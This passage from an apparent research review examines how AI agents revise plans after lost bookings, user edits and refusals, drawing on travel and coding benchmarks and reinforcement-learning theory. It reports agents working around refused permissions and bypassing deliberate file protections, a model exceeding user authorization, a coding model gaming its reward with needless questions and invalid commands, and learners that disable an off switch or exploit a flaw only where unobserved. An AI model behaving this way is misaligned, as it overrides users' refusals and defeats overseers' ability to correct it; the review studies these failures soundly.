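A revised itinerary must be feasible before either measure is considered. It counts as a repair only if it passes TREK's checks on the traveller's requirements, budget, timing and distances, and uses nothing that has become unavailable. The ideal revision is the valid itinerary with the smallest edit count, though none of the three methods is guaranteed to find it. If no valid itinerary exists, the system must report this rather than relax the traveller's requirements without saying so.

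### Three ways to revise

LLM–Z3 replans from scratch, without using the itinerary the traveller has already accepted. A language model extracts the requirements from the traveller's request, and Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, looks for an itinerary that meets them. The researchers then compare the new itinerary with the accepted one. If the traveller had changed a draft by hand before accepting it, the change would remain in the new itinerary only by chance or because the request also mentioned it.

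IPyHOPPER is one of the three hierarchical repair algorithms that Zaidins and colleagues compared, and it uses no language model. It rebuilds a tree of tasks from the accepted itinerary, simulates the trip to find the action that fails, and repairs the tree from that point upwards, much as SHOPFixer does.

In the third method, a language model edits the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items, and leaves the rest unchanged. These operations come from *iTIMO* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and the benchmark calls its version the iTIMO adapter. The model gets two rounds to handle one loss, three rounds for two losses and four rounds for three losses.

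The researchers ran LLM–Z3 and the iTIMO adapter with three models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. They used 500 cases in which one booking was lost, and 375 of these could be repaired. In the other 125, the traveller required a particular hotel that had become unavailable, so the correct response was to report that the trip was no longer possible. In another 200 cases, all repairable, two or three bookings were lost at once.

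### What each method kept

| Method and model | Success, one loss (%) | Edits | Slots kept (%) | Success, several losses (%) | Edits | Slots kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM–Z3, Gemini | 97.0 | 6.6 | 65 | 93.0 | 9.1 | 57 |
| LLM–Z3, DeepSeek | 84.6 | 6.6 | 65 | 85.5 | 9.1 | 57 |
| LLM–Z3, Qwen | 91.0 | 6.6 | 65 | 84.0 | 9.0 | 57 |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8 | 1.0 | 93 | 89.0 | 2.2 | 87 |
| iTIMO adapter, Gemini | 87.8 | 1.0 | 93 | 67.0 | 2.1 | 86 |
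| iTIMO adapter, DeepSeek | 88.6 | 1.0 | 92 | 75.5 | 2.2 | 87 |
| iTIMO adapter, Qwen | 67.0 | 1.0 | 92 | 67.0 | 2.2 | 86 |

The success rates for one loss count correct reports that a trip was impossible as successes. The figures for edits and for slots kept are averages over successful repairs only.

After a single loss, LLM–Z3 with Gemini succeeded in 485 of 500 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484, but LLM–Z3 changed much more of the itinerary. One edit removed about 7 per cent of the slots, so a typical itinerary had about 14. IPyHOPPER changed one of these, while LLM–Z3 changed about five, some of which were sets of several attractions. The gap remained among the 346 cases that both methods repaired, so it can't be explained by IPyHOPPER succeeding on easier trips.

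When trips had lost several items, LLM–Z3 with Gemini had the highest success rate, but IPyHOPPER did better than LLM–Z3 with either of the other models. The iTIMO adapter was less reliable overall, although with DeepSeek it repaired 46 of the 50 trips that had lost a flight and an attraction, more than any other method. With Gemini, it repaired only 19 of the 50 that had lost a flight, a hotel and an attraction. The groups contained different itineraries, so the number of losses may not explain this difference.

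How often a system identified impossible trips depended heavily on the model. IPyHOPPER identified all 125 impossible trips, as did the iTIMO adapter with Gemini or DeepSeek, but the adapter with Qwen identified only 60. LLM–Z3 with DeepSeek repaired more trips than the adapter with the same model, but its overall success rate was lower because it identified only 85 of the impossible ones.

Even small edits could require a lot of computation. After one loss, the iTIMO adapter used about 19,500 to 24,200 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per trip, while LLM–Z3 used fewer than 1,400. IPyHOPPER usually took about two seconds, but after several losses it reached its five-minute limit on 12 of the 200 trips. These timeouts accounted for more than half of its 22 failures.

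The comparison is better evidence about these three programs than about replanning, repair and editing in general, because the programs also differed in how many alternatives they could try, what feedback they received and how long they could run. The advantage in stability is large enough to be convincing, but the success rates could change considerably with a different time limit or model.

The successful repairs evidently replaced or dropped only the lost items. If IPyHOPPER made exactly one edit for each lost booking, its average number of edits over the trips it repaired would be 2.23, which is the reported figure. The same calculation reproduces the iTIMO adapter's averages after several losses with all three models.

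### When to repair, replan or abandon

Tewari's theory, dated November 2026, asks when a small repair of this kind is worth making. The agent compares three payoffs:

- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σD_R
- Replan: V − c_P − σD_P
- Abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and d is the share of the remaining steps that the disruption affects. Repairing the old plan takes c_R(d) in computation and delay, and the result may be worse than the best plan by Δ(d). Replanning takes c_P regardless of d and, by assumption, finds the best plan. D_R and D_P are the distances of the repaired and new plans from the old one. W is the value of doing something else, such as passing the problem to a person.

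The penalty σ represents the burden that each unit of plan distance places on other people, who may have approved the old plan, coordinated their own work with it or made commitments because of it. The agent's designers have to choose σ because the agent would otherwise ignore this burden.

As the damage spreads, repairing takes more work and produces worse plans, while the payoff from replanning stays the same. The agent should therefore repair the plan if the damage is below a certain threshold. Above it, the agent should replan, or abandon the goal if W is higher than the payoff from replanning. If σ is high enough, repair beats replanning at any level of damage.

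In Tewari's illustrative example, the best plan is worth 40, and the disruption affects half of the old plan's 30 steps. Repairing the old plan takes 2.6 off that value, produces a plan worth 2.8 less than the best one, and has a plan distance of 3.75. Replanning takes off 3 and has a plan distance of 24. If σ is zero, repair is worth 34.6 and replanning 37, so the agent should replan. If σ is 0.25, repair is worth 33.6 and replanning 31, so it should repair. The two are equal when σ is about 0.12. Raising σ from zero to 0.25 also raises the share of affected steps above which the agent should replan, from about 32 per cent to about 65 per cent.

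The amount of damage depends on how the steps are connected, because the agent has to recheck the lost step and every step that depends on it. If each step is equally likely to fail, the average number to recheck is

1 + R(G)/n

where n is the number of steps and R(G) is the number of ordered pairs in which the later step depends on the earlier one, directly or through others. For a chain of five steps, R(G) is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, so the average is 1 + 10/5 = 3. For five independent steps, R(G) is 0 and the average is 1. Splitting a plan into parallel chains falls between these extremes. For example, the average is 3.5 for one chain of six steps and 2 for two chains of three.

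After a person strikes a step, the agent should count the steps that depend on it, because people don't strike steps at random. This count is a worst case for how far the damage can spread. Trips have many dependencies, since a later flight can make someone miss a visit, and Tewari predicts that replanning should become competitive with repair in such domains after fairly modest damage. Yet IPyHOPPER repaired almost 96 per cent of the repairable single losses with one edit each. Substituting a similar flight or hotel usually kept the damage from spreading.

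In Tewari's model, this is an advantage of substitutes because less damage makes repair more attractive. The model has no separate term for whether a person objected to that effect. The objection could reduce the value of the repaired plan, but only if someone included it in the agent's objective.

Tewari checked the mathematics with a separate program, which found no violations in 1.6 million evaluations of randomly generated cases. This supports the derivations but does not show that real agents or their users have costs like those in the model. Tewari also compares the theory with the itinerary benchmark, where replanning overtook hierarchical repair only with the strongest model and after several losses. The theory can accommodate this result, but Tewari placed the benchmark's four conditions on the model's map by judgement and fitted no parameters to the data. Tewari ran no experiments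 with deployed agents. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses possible investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

### Plans that a person has approved

Language models are making new plans easier to produce. Tewari concludes that when replanning takes no effort, the only remaining reason to keep a plan is that others rely on it. If σ is also zero, repair can only be slower or produce a worse plan, so the agent should replan after every disturbance. In the example above, making replanning effortless raises its payoff at σ = 0.25 from 31 to 34, slightly more than the 33.6 from repair, so the agent would discard a plan that it would previously have repaired.

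A person's approval protects a plan only if the designers include a penalty for changing it. If they leave σ at zero, the agent may replace most of the approved steps because a new plan is slightly better, and the person will then have to review the new plan.

The penalty for changing a plan needs to reflect how the person reviews changes. Tewari distinguishes the fixed effort of any new review from the additional effort for each changed step. The fixed effort is the same for repair and replanning, so it does not favour either. A small repair saves no reviewing time if the manager rereads the whole plan after every revision, but it can save a lot if the manager reads only the changes.

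The claim that only reliance matters also assumes that the agent can find and recognize the best plan. In the itinerary benchmark, LLM–Z3 with Qwen left more than a tenth of the repairable single losses unrepaired. An extension of Tewari's model allows for such failures, which make replanning less attractive even when computation is free. The person may also have checked an approved plan for something that the agent's objective leaves out, which would be a reason to keep the plan even if nobody had relied on it yet.

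However, penalizing plan distance does not ensure that the revision respects a strike. In the helpline example, the revision with B′ is closer to the draft than the one with D and E, so raising σ makes B′ relatively more attractive. The penalty discourages large changes, but the manager may object to a small one.

In Tewari's model of repeated disruptions, each repair adds "patch debt", a penalty for working with a plan that the agent has already patched several times. Once this penalty is high enough, the best policy is to replan from scratch. If the agent has recorded a person's edits only in the old plan, it may lose them all at that point, so it also has to record the items the person struck out somewhere outside the plan.

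### Lost bookings and rejected bookings

Neither the itinerary benchmark nor Tewari's theory covers what happens after a person objects to a step. The benchmark's disruptions are lost resources, for which a close replacement is normally welcome. If the Lisbon hotel has no rooms left, a similar hotel next door is probably the best repair, but it has the same fault if the traveller removed the first hotel because the street is noisy at night.

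The benchmark would give that replacement the same score in both cases: one edit, with 90 per cent of the slots kept. A hotel in a quieter district might be too far from one of Tuesday's attractions, in which case a second edit would be needed and only 80 per cent of the slots would be kept. Unless the traveller's request required a quiet hotel, the rule of fewest edits would favour the hotel next door.

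Replanning could bring back a hotel that the traveller removed. Suppose the traveller replaces hotel X with hotel Y and accepts the trip, and then Y becomes unavailable. Returning to X takes one edit, the same as choosing any other hotel. Preservation would not detect this, because it counts only what was in the accepted itinerary, which did not include X.

A test could catch this if it kept a list of requirements across revisions. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for travel planning. Each requirement stays in force until the user changes or cancels it, and the benchmark gives separate scores for making the latest change and for still meeting earlier requirements. Of the 18 models tested, Gemma-4-31B was best at making requested changes, and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview was best at meeting earlier requirements. But the list would have to include "not hotel X", and a ban on X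 alone would still allow the hotel next door.

Some research on travel disruptions includes reasons that sound like objections. *TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 disrupted trips, with disruptions that included dirty hotels, unsafe locations and crowded restaurants as well as closures and cancelled flights. Its automatic scores are still higher for revisions that stay close to the original. Three experts who reviewed 100 revised trips also praised replacements of the same type in the same area, but they called the fix superficial when the new venue had similar limitations.

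One of TripTide's examples shows that a very different replacement can also be a poor choice. A traveller who likes Mexican and Italian food had lunch planned at a taqueria, where cheap Tuesday deals caused long waits. The model replaced it with a creperie, which Karmakar and colleagues criticized for ignoring the traveller's tastes. A good replacement would have kept the cuisine and avoided the queue. Finding one depends on identifying which feature of the original caused the problem. Here the disruption included the reason, but a traveller who only strikes an item from the plan doesn't give one.

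*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares losses and objections directly, though for household tasks rather than travel. An agent asked to remove wrinkles from a suit may learn that there is no iron at home, or that the user is worried about tools that generate high heat. The missing iron rules out one tool, while the worry about heat also rules out close substitutes that work the same way. The agent learns of each constraint only when it proposes a plan that violates that constraint.

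On average across ten models, agents broke user constraints they already knew about 0.50 times per task, and environmental constraints they already knew about 0.30 times. Their plans ran into about 2.4 user constraints per turn, compared with about 0.9 environmental ones, so they had many more user constraints to break again, and the gap does not show that they took users' objections less seriously. The pattern also varied between models. GPT-5 repeated both kinds of violation about equally often, at 0.20 per task, while GPT-5-Nano repeated environmental violations nearly three times as often as user ones.

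## Coding agents after a user changes their work or refuses a step

People who program with an agent can change the work itself as well as the plan, whereas a traveller or a manager usually edits a plan before anyone carries it out. The person and the agent both edit the same repository, the files that make up a program. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed a collection of real coding sessions and found changes attributed to the user in 59 per cent of them. They then built a benchmark to test how agents respond when the user's change is wrong.

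### Making the counter-edits

The main tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source software. An agent receives the report and the code, and its fix must make certain failing tests pass without breaking others that already pass.

A counter-edit is a small change that looks like a sensible contribution to the fix but conflicts with it. To place each one, Tan and colleagues had three models attempt the task and looked for lines the attempts had in common. A separate agent, based on GPT 5.5, then edited the code near those lines as a confident but mistaken developer might. It could see the correct repair and run the tests, but was not allowed to alter the tests or cause an obvious crash. The average counter-edit changed 7 lines, compared with about 13 for the correct repair.

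In one task, a function in the web framework Django renames a record but saves the new name to the wrong database. The correct repair is to specify which database the function should use. The counter-edit makes the function exit before renaming the record unless the record is in the default database. According to a comment in the code, a later step will deal with records in other databases.

Tan and colleagues ran three checks on the edits:

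- The correct repair passes the tests by itself.
- The counter-edit by itself does not.
- The two together still fail.

The third check is meant to prevent an agent from succeeding by writing the standard repair and leaving the user's change in place. Of the 200 tasks, 150 had an edit that passed all three checks. In another 42, the correct repair could no longer be applied to the edited code, so nobody could test the two together. The remaining 8 had no usable edit, and the agent received only messages.

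The benchmark inserts the edit when the agent reads or changes the relevant code. It tries up to three times, so the edit may come back after the agent removes it. Each time, GPT-4o writes a message as a user who sincerely believes the edit is right. In the first message, the user asks the agent to continue from the edit. In the second, the user is firmer and mentions having already checked this code. In the third, the user insists that the agent stop reverting the edit.

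### What counts as a correct response

An agent succeeds if its final code passes the original tests. It usually has to remove or neutralize the user's edit to pass them, even though the user asked it to keep the edit.

The manager needs the opposite behavior from the helpline planner, but the two cases differ in what the person wants. The user in SWE-Touch wants the problem fixed, as the agent does, but is wrong about how to fix it. The manager may have removed B because of how it would affect customers. An agent that always restored its own version after an edit could do well on SWE-Touch, but it would put B back into the helpline plan.

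The score also does not distinguish an agent that explains the conflict to the user from one that overwrites the edit without comment. Explaining would not have changed the simulated user's mind, because it was instructed never to express uncertainty. With a real user, explaining could matter a great deal, since the user might know something the tests do not cover.

Tan and colleagues say their results apply to this kind of conflicting edit, not to everything users do. They suggest that future training also include helpful, incomplete and ambiguous edits, so that agents learn not to accept or revert every edit automatically.

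### How the agents did

Nine models attempted the 200 tasks three times alone and three times with counter-edits.

| Model | Solved alone (%) | Solved with counter-edits (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
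| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. How well a model worked alone only roughly predicted how much it would lose. For example, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about equally good alone, but M2.7 lost almost three times as much.

The code edits hurt performance much more than the insistent messages did. In a smaller comparison of four models, messages without an edit changed the success rate by between −2 and +3 points, which could easily be chance, since each figure comes from a single run. Edits without messages lowered the success rate for all four models, by 1 to 9.5 points. Adding messages to the edits helped only one of the four, even though a message that announces an edit should help an agent find it.

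The agents also coped well with correct user edits. When Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models a small step towards the right repair, the models' average success rate changed by only 0.1 points, whereas counter-edits lowered it by 7.2 points. The models evidently had difficulty with user edits only when the edits conflicted with the task.

Losses were smaller on two sets of 25 longer tasks, averaging 4.9 and 3.4 points. On the second set, several models solved almost nothing even when working alone, so their scores could not fall much.

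### Keeping, opposing and questioning the edits

Tan and colleagues had GPT 5.5 classify how agents responded to the user's last edit in 90 runs, ten for each model. The agent opposed the edit in 64 runs, by removing it, replacing it or working against it, and kept it or built on it in 25. It did neither in the remaining run. This last category would include agents that only inspected or discussed the edit, so the agents almost never left the matter open for the user to decide. The labels do not distinguish agents that noticed the edit from those that unknowingly overwrote it while rewriting the code around it.

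The sample contains roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so these figures are not estimates for all runs. Opposing the edit did not guarantee success, since 18 of the 64 runs in which the agent opposed it still failed.

Tan and colleagues also examined 526 runs in which a model that had solved a task alone failed it when the user made counter-edits. In 63.3 per cent, the user's conflicting change was still active at the end. In 13.9 per cent, the agent had replaced it with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6 per cent it had corrected only part of the problem. The two MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the conflicting change in more than 70 per cent of their failures. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 17.2 per cent and more often wrote a faulty replacement.

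In this study, GPT 5.5 helped choose where the edits went, wrote them, took the test and classified the results. It also had the smallest loss. Claude Opus 4.8 only took the test and lost almost as little, so familiarity with the edits is unlikely to fully explain GPT 5.5's result. GPT 5.5 also classified the results without seeing which model they came from.

In individual runs, agents mishandled edits in ways other than simply giving in to the user. In the Django renaming task, GLM 5.1 corrected the line that saved to the wrong database but left the user's early stop above it, so the corrected line never ran for the databases that needed it. In another task, GPT 5.5 found the user's change and decided to build on it to avoid reverting it by accident.

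In a task about web forms, the user's edit added a delete box to blank entries, which were not supposed to have one. Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in material an agent reads in order to steer the agent. It ignored the messages and wrote the correct fix itself, but it never removed the user's code, which appeared three times in the final file.

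### When a person refuses a request

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. If the user refuses, the agent has lost one step but still has the task, much like a planner after a strike. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people make these decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, used the answers to write a questionnaire, and surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

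One interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask before acting. The interviewee refused several requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said.

Salerno and colleagues do not conclude that the agent broke a rule. Agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task, and users often want this, for instance when the agent can finish without opening a sensitive file. But if the user refused because of what the action was meant to achieve, achieving it another way overrides the refusal. The interviewee could not tell which of these had happened.

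Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid an agent to read a password file, or forbid it to do anything that requires a password. The user would then be stating the scope of the refusal, in the sense used for the helpline plan.

The account is one person's recollection, and the researchers had no logs to check it against. The survey also does not show how common such experiences are, because the researchers dropped a question about unexpected behaviour after finding its answer options too restrictive.

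The survey is more informative about why people refuse. Almost 62 per cent of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data. About 69 per cent were less likely than usual to let it delete files, and 67 per cent were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. Each of these objections leaves the agent with different options.

Suppose an agent is tidying a project and asks to delete a folder of old test results. The user refuses, and the agent considers emptying the folder instead. If the user still needs the results, emptying the folder is a near substitute and does the same damage. If the user feared the command would delete other folders too, removing the old files one at a time could be a good repair.

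The user might also want the folder gone but prefer to delete it personally. The interviewee whose agent stopped asking felt this way about deletions in general, and would first ask the agent for its reason. Unlike the manager in the helpline example, this user accepts the result but does not want the agent to produce it, so any method the agent used would be wrong.

A refusal is probably better evidence of what someone wants than an approval is. A third of respondents had become less careful with permission requests over time, and about a fifth approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who usually clicks "allow" has to break the habit to refuse, so a refusal suggests a definite objection, though it doesn't show what the person objects to.

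### What the agent learns from a refusal

An agent's next move depends partly on the information the surrounding software gives it about the refusal. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's requests to applications, such as a calendar, against a list of permissions. The application reports which data each request would affect, and the system blocks the request if the agent lacks permission for that data. If the agent isn't allowed to change October's events, the system blocks every request that the application correctly reports as changing them, including requests to delete or move them.

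This is closer to forbidding an outcome than to forbidding a step, but it can still miss what an agent infers from data it is allowed to read. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that is allowed to read this week's events but not next week's. If an event this week is marked as weekly, the agent can infer that it will happen next week too.

After a block, the agent receives an error message and responds according to its standing instructions. In "ask" mode, it asks the user for the missing permission and, where it can, specifies the access it was denied. In "skip" mode, it suggests a workaround that avoids the protected data, or asks the user how to proceed. In two other modes, a language model works out which permissions are missing. One waits for the user's approval. The other, called YOLO, grants the permissions immediately, and Sharma and Grossman say it is not secure.

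Ask and skip modes suit a system in which a block usually means that nobody has granted permission yet. They are less suitable after a deliberate refusal, because ask mode would ask again when the user had just said no, and skip mode could produce a near substitute. The user can still reject a suggestion, as long as the agent waits for an answer before acting on it.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) advises on how to word a refusal. A harness is the program that carries out the actions a language model requests. In Joshi's view, a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. The message should instead say that the action was not performed and name the source of the refusal, such as the user, a rule, a safety check or nobody being present to answer. If a firm rule caused the refusal, the message should also forbid workarounds.

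The source of a denial affects what the agent can reasonably do next. If nobody was present when the agent asked to delete a folder, it can leave the folder alone and ask again later. If the user refused, the agent has reason to doubt any other action with the same effect. Telling the agent that the deletion did not happen also keeps it from continuing as if the folder were gone.

A misleading message can cause the opposite mistake, leading an agent to think the user refused a step. Joshi describes a permission request that is still open when the program shuts down. The program may answer "cancel" as it closes, and the agent then treats this as a refusal. The agent might abandon a step the user didn't object to.

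Messages from the user also need to be clearly identifiable as the user's. Joshi's design marks everything the person types as coming from them. Such a mark might have helped Claude Opus 4.8 recognize the user's messages in SWE-Touch, although the model would still have had to deal with the code.

The recommended wording does not specify what a refusal covers. An agent that reads "The user refused, and the folder was not deleted" knows who objected but not whether emptying the folder is acceptable. The user has to clarify this, or the agent has to ask.

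There is also little evidence that the wording changes what models do. Joshi built a harness and confirmed in tests that every refusal message includes the source of the refusal and a statement that the action was not performed. Joshi leaves open whether models will retry a refused action in a slightly different form, and says that the text can discourage but not prevent this. A harness could also end the agent's turn after several refusals, which would stop it from trying one variant after another but would also cut off acceptable alternatives. Joshi does not know how many refusals to allow.

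### Blocks that nobody explains

Sometimes an agent is blocked without any message from a person, for example by a file it is not allowed to change. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that three models each bypassed such a protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. An explicit rule against bypassing it reduced the figures to 0, 0 and 13. In an earlier audit of other models, *Door’s Locked, Try the Window*, Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer (2026) found that only an instruction to stop and report reliably prevented such workarounds.

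The high figures may have an innocent explanation. Files can become protected by accident, and an agent that corrects a faulty setting to finish its task is being helpful. Lim and Neo acknowledge that, without a rule, an agent could mistake the block for a broken permission. If so, the agent is like the driver with the flat tyre, dealing with an obstacle rather than someone's objection.

The results with the explicit rule partly support this reading. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely once they had the rule, as they would if they had previously mistaken it for a fault. But the rule both identified the protection as intentional and required the models to respect it. A model that had already recognized the protection as intentional, but had not been told to respect it, would have changed its behaviour in the same way. Lim and Neo describe one run without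 the rule in which GPT-5.6 Terra identified the protection as deliberate and continued anyway. A clearer test would be to tell the agent that the protection was deliberate without forbidding anything.

The innocent reading does not fit the other 13 runs, all by Kimi K3, because the model's instructions included the rule. In one, the model acknowledged the rule and concluded that it needed to work around it. But Kimi K3 got round the protection far less often with the rule than without it, so the lack of an explanation may account for much of its behaviour too.

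Outside such audits, developers have seen agents exceed their authority. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report of cases where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what a user had authorized in order to keep a task running.

A plain prohibition appears to work better in one audit than in the other, but the audits used different models, tasks and wording, so the difference does not show that newer models are more obedient. An instruction to stop and report is plausibly more reliable than a prohibition because it gives the agent an acceptable way to end without finishing, just as the helpline planner could return A and C and report that they fall 13 short. A prohibition removes some of the agent's options but leaves it with an unfinished task, so it will look for the next option, according to the nearest unblocked strategy argument.

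The drawback is that the agent will also stop when the block is a fault. A user at the keyboard can resolve this quickly, but an agent working overnight may lose hours because of an unintended setting.

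## What a system learns from being overridden or corrected

The coding agents in these tests started each run from scratch, so a refusal in one run could not affect the next. If a system keeps learning while people use it, their edits become part of its training. It might learn why people edit its plans, or it might only learn to produce plans that people leave alone, for example by describing a step so vaguely that nobody objects to it.

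### Which algorithms adapt to overrides

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards. The standard model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The system learns a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

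This model assumes that the action the policy chooses is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one component, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the system's policy is π. If a manager deletes B from every plan, the probability of B is zero whatever the planner proposes. Because the component depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks how the system would behave in other states before letting it act.

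Q-learning, a common algorithm, ignores overrides. For each action in each state, it keeps an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow. After each step, it updates the estimate for the action that actually happened, assuming it can take the best available action next. If a supervisor replaces the system's chosen action with another, Q-learning updates the estimate for the replacement and leaves the estimate for the original action unchanged.

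Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates its estimates using one particular next action instead of the best one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action its own policy would choose, so it ignores overrides too. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually taken next, so it learns to avoid situations where a supervisor will override it, but once in such a situation, it still tries the same action.

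Evolution strategies adapt fully to overrides. They try variations on a whole policy and keep the changes that bring in more reward, whatever the reason. If overrides lower the reward, a policy that prevents them scores better. It can prevent them by changing its surroundings, for example by disabling an off switch, or by making its own behaviour look acceptable. A helpline planner trained this way might submit its plans when the manager is busy, or rename B "modernizing customer contact".

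Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. The proof applies to systems that store their estimates in a table and keep experiencing every action in every state. A manager who always deleted B would break the second condition, because the planner would never learn B's value.

### The experiments

In one experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, though one time in ten it ends up in the other. The agent can exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

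| Algorithm | Usually enters | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rules of the task. An agent that entered reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Each algorithm settled on the same behaviour in all 100 training runs.

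Evolution strategies received the most reward by behaving well where the supervisor looked and exploiting the flaw in the reward where doing so gained them more. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa received the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their repeated failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

The other two experiments used small grids on which an agent walks to a goal. On one grid, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. On the other grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves are then random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

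An algorithm that ignores interference will ignore both the supervisor and the whisky. The designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by deciding what counts as an override. If the designer treats drunkenness as part of how the world works, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky and still leaves the switch alone.

If the designer treats the manager's edits as overrides, the planner has no incentive to evade them. But it also learns nothing from them, so it may propose B every month, and the manager will have to delete it each time. The planner also gives up reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the model as a causal diagram, points out that ignoring how overrides work is generally not the best policy for the agent.

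### Language models trained on people's responses

Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) extend this analysis to language models in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*. They consider direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Under the theory's assumptions, a model trained by DPO is optimal only if its actions take effect unchanged.

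In the paper's example, a group solving a logic puzzle sees four cards, D, A, 4 and 7, and must find the smallest set to turn over to test whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7. If a model suggests turning over an odd number but doesn't tell the group to leave the 4 alone, the group may wrongly turn over A, 7 and 4. In simulated discussions, a model trained to cope with such changes helped groups reach correct answers significantly more often than models trained by common methods did.

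Langlois and Everitt's reasoning implies that a model has no incentive to prevent changes to its actions if it disregards those changes. But training data can reintroduce this incentive. If people rate plans higher when they didn't need to edit them, training favours plans that escape editing, including those whose faults nobody noticed.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model, Composer. The company releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made to users' code. Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the company had not noticed and changed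 the reward.

In another case, the company had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The company then began counting invalid commands as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated test, because users are trying to get something done. That holds for tricks that users notice. The company also reports that Composer's edits became 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in users' code. This increase could come from making better edits or from attempting only safe ones. This is the company's own account, and nobody has checked it independently.

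### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

Some robots learn directly from the fact that a person stepped in. A method called RLIF gives a robot a negative reward whenever a person intervenes. One advantage, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), is that the person's corrective action need not be close to the best one.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that a system can learn to avoid interventions by avoiding the task. A supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and when trained with RLIF it learned to stay away from the ground. A planner that never proposed anything would also give the manager nothing to strike out.

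How much a system can learn depends on when the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, only that policy avoids interventions, but if the supervisor prevents just one bad action, many useless policies avoid them. Pronovost and colleagues therefore combine the penalty for interventions with a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy that already encoded some information about the task. With this method, their lander landed successfully. They also prove that the policy that solves this combined objective never has a higher intervention rate than the earlier policy.

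For the helpline planner, the earlier policy is the old cost-cutting rule. That rule reflects the company's need to save 30 thousand, so keeping the planner close to it would discourage the planner from proposing nothing. But the rule contains no information about customers and still ranks B′ next after the manager strikes only B, so the planner has to get the manager's reason from another source.

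### A push as evidence about the objective

A robot carries a coffee mug too high above a table, and a person pushes its arm down. Robots traditionally gave way to such a push and then returned to their planned path, so the person had to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues proposed that the robot treat the push as evidence that its objective was wrong.

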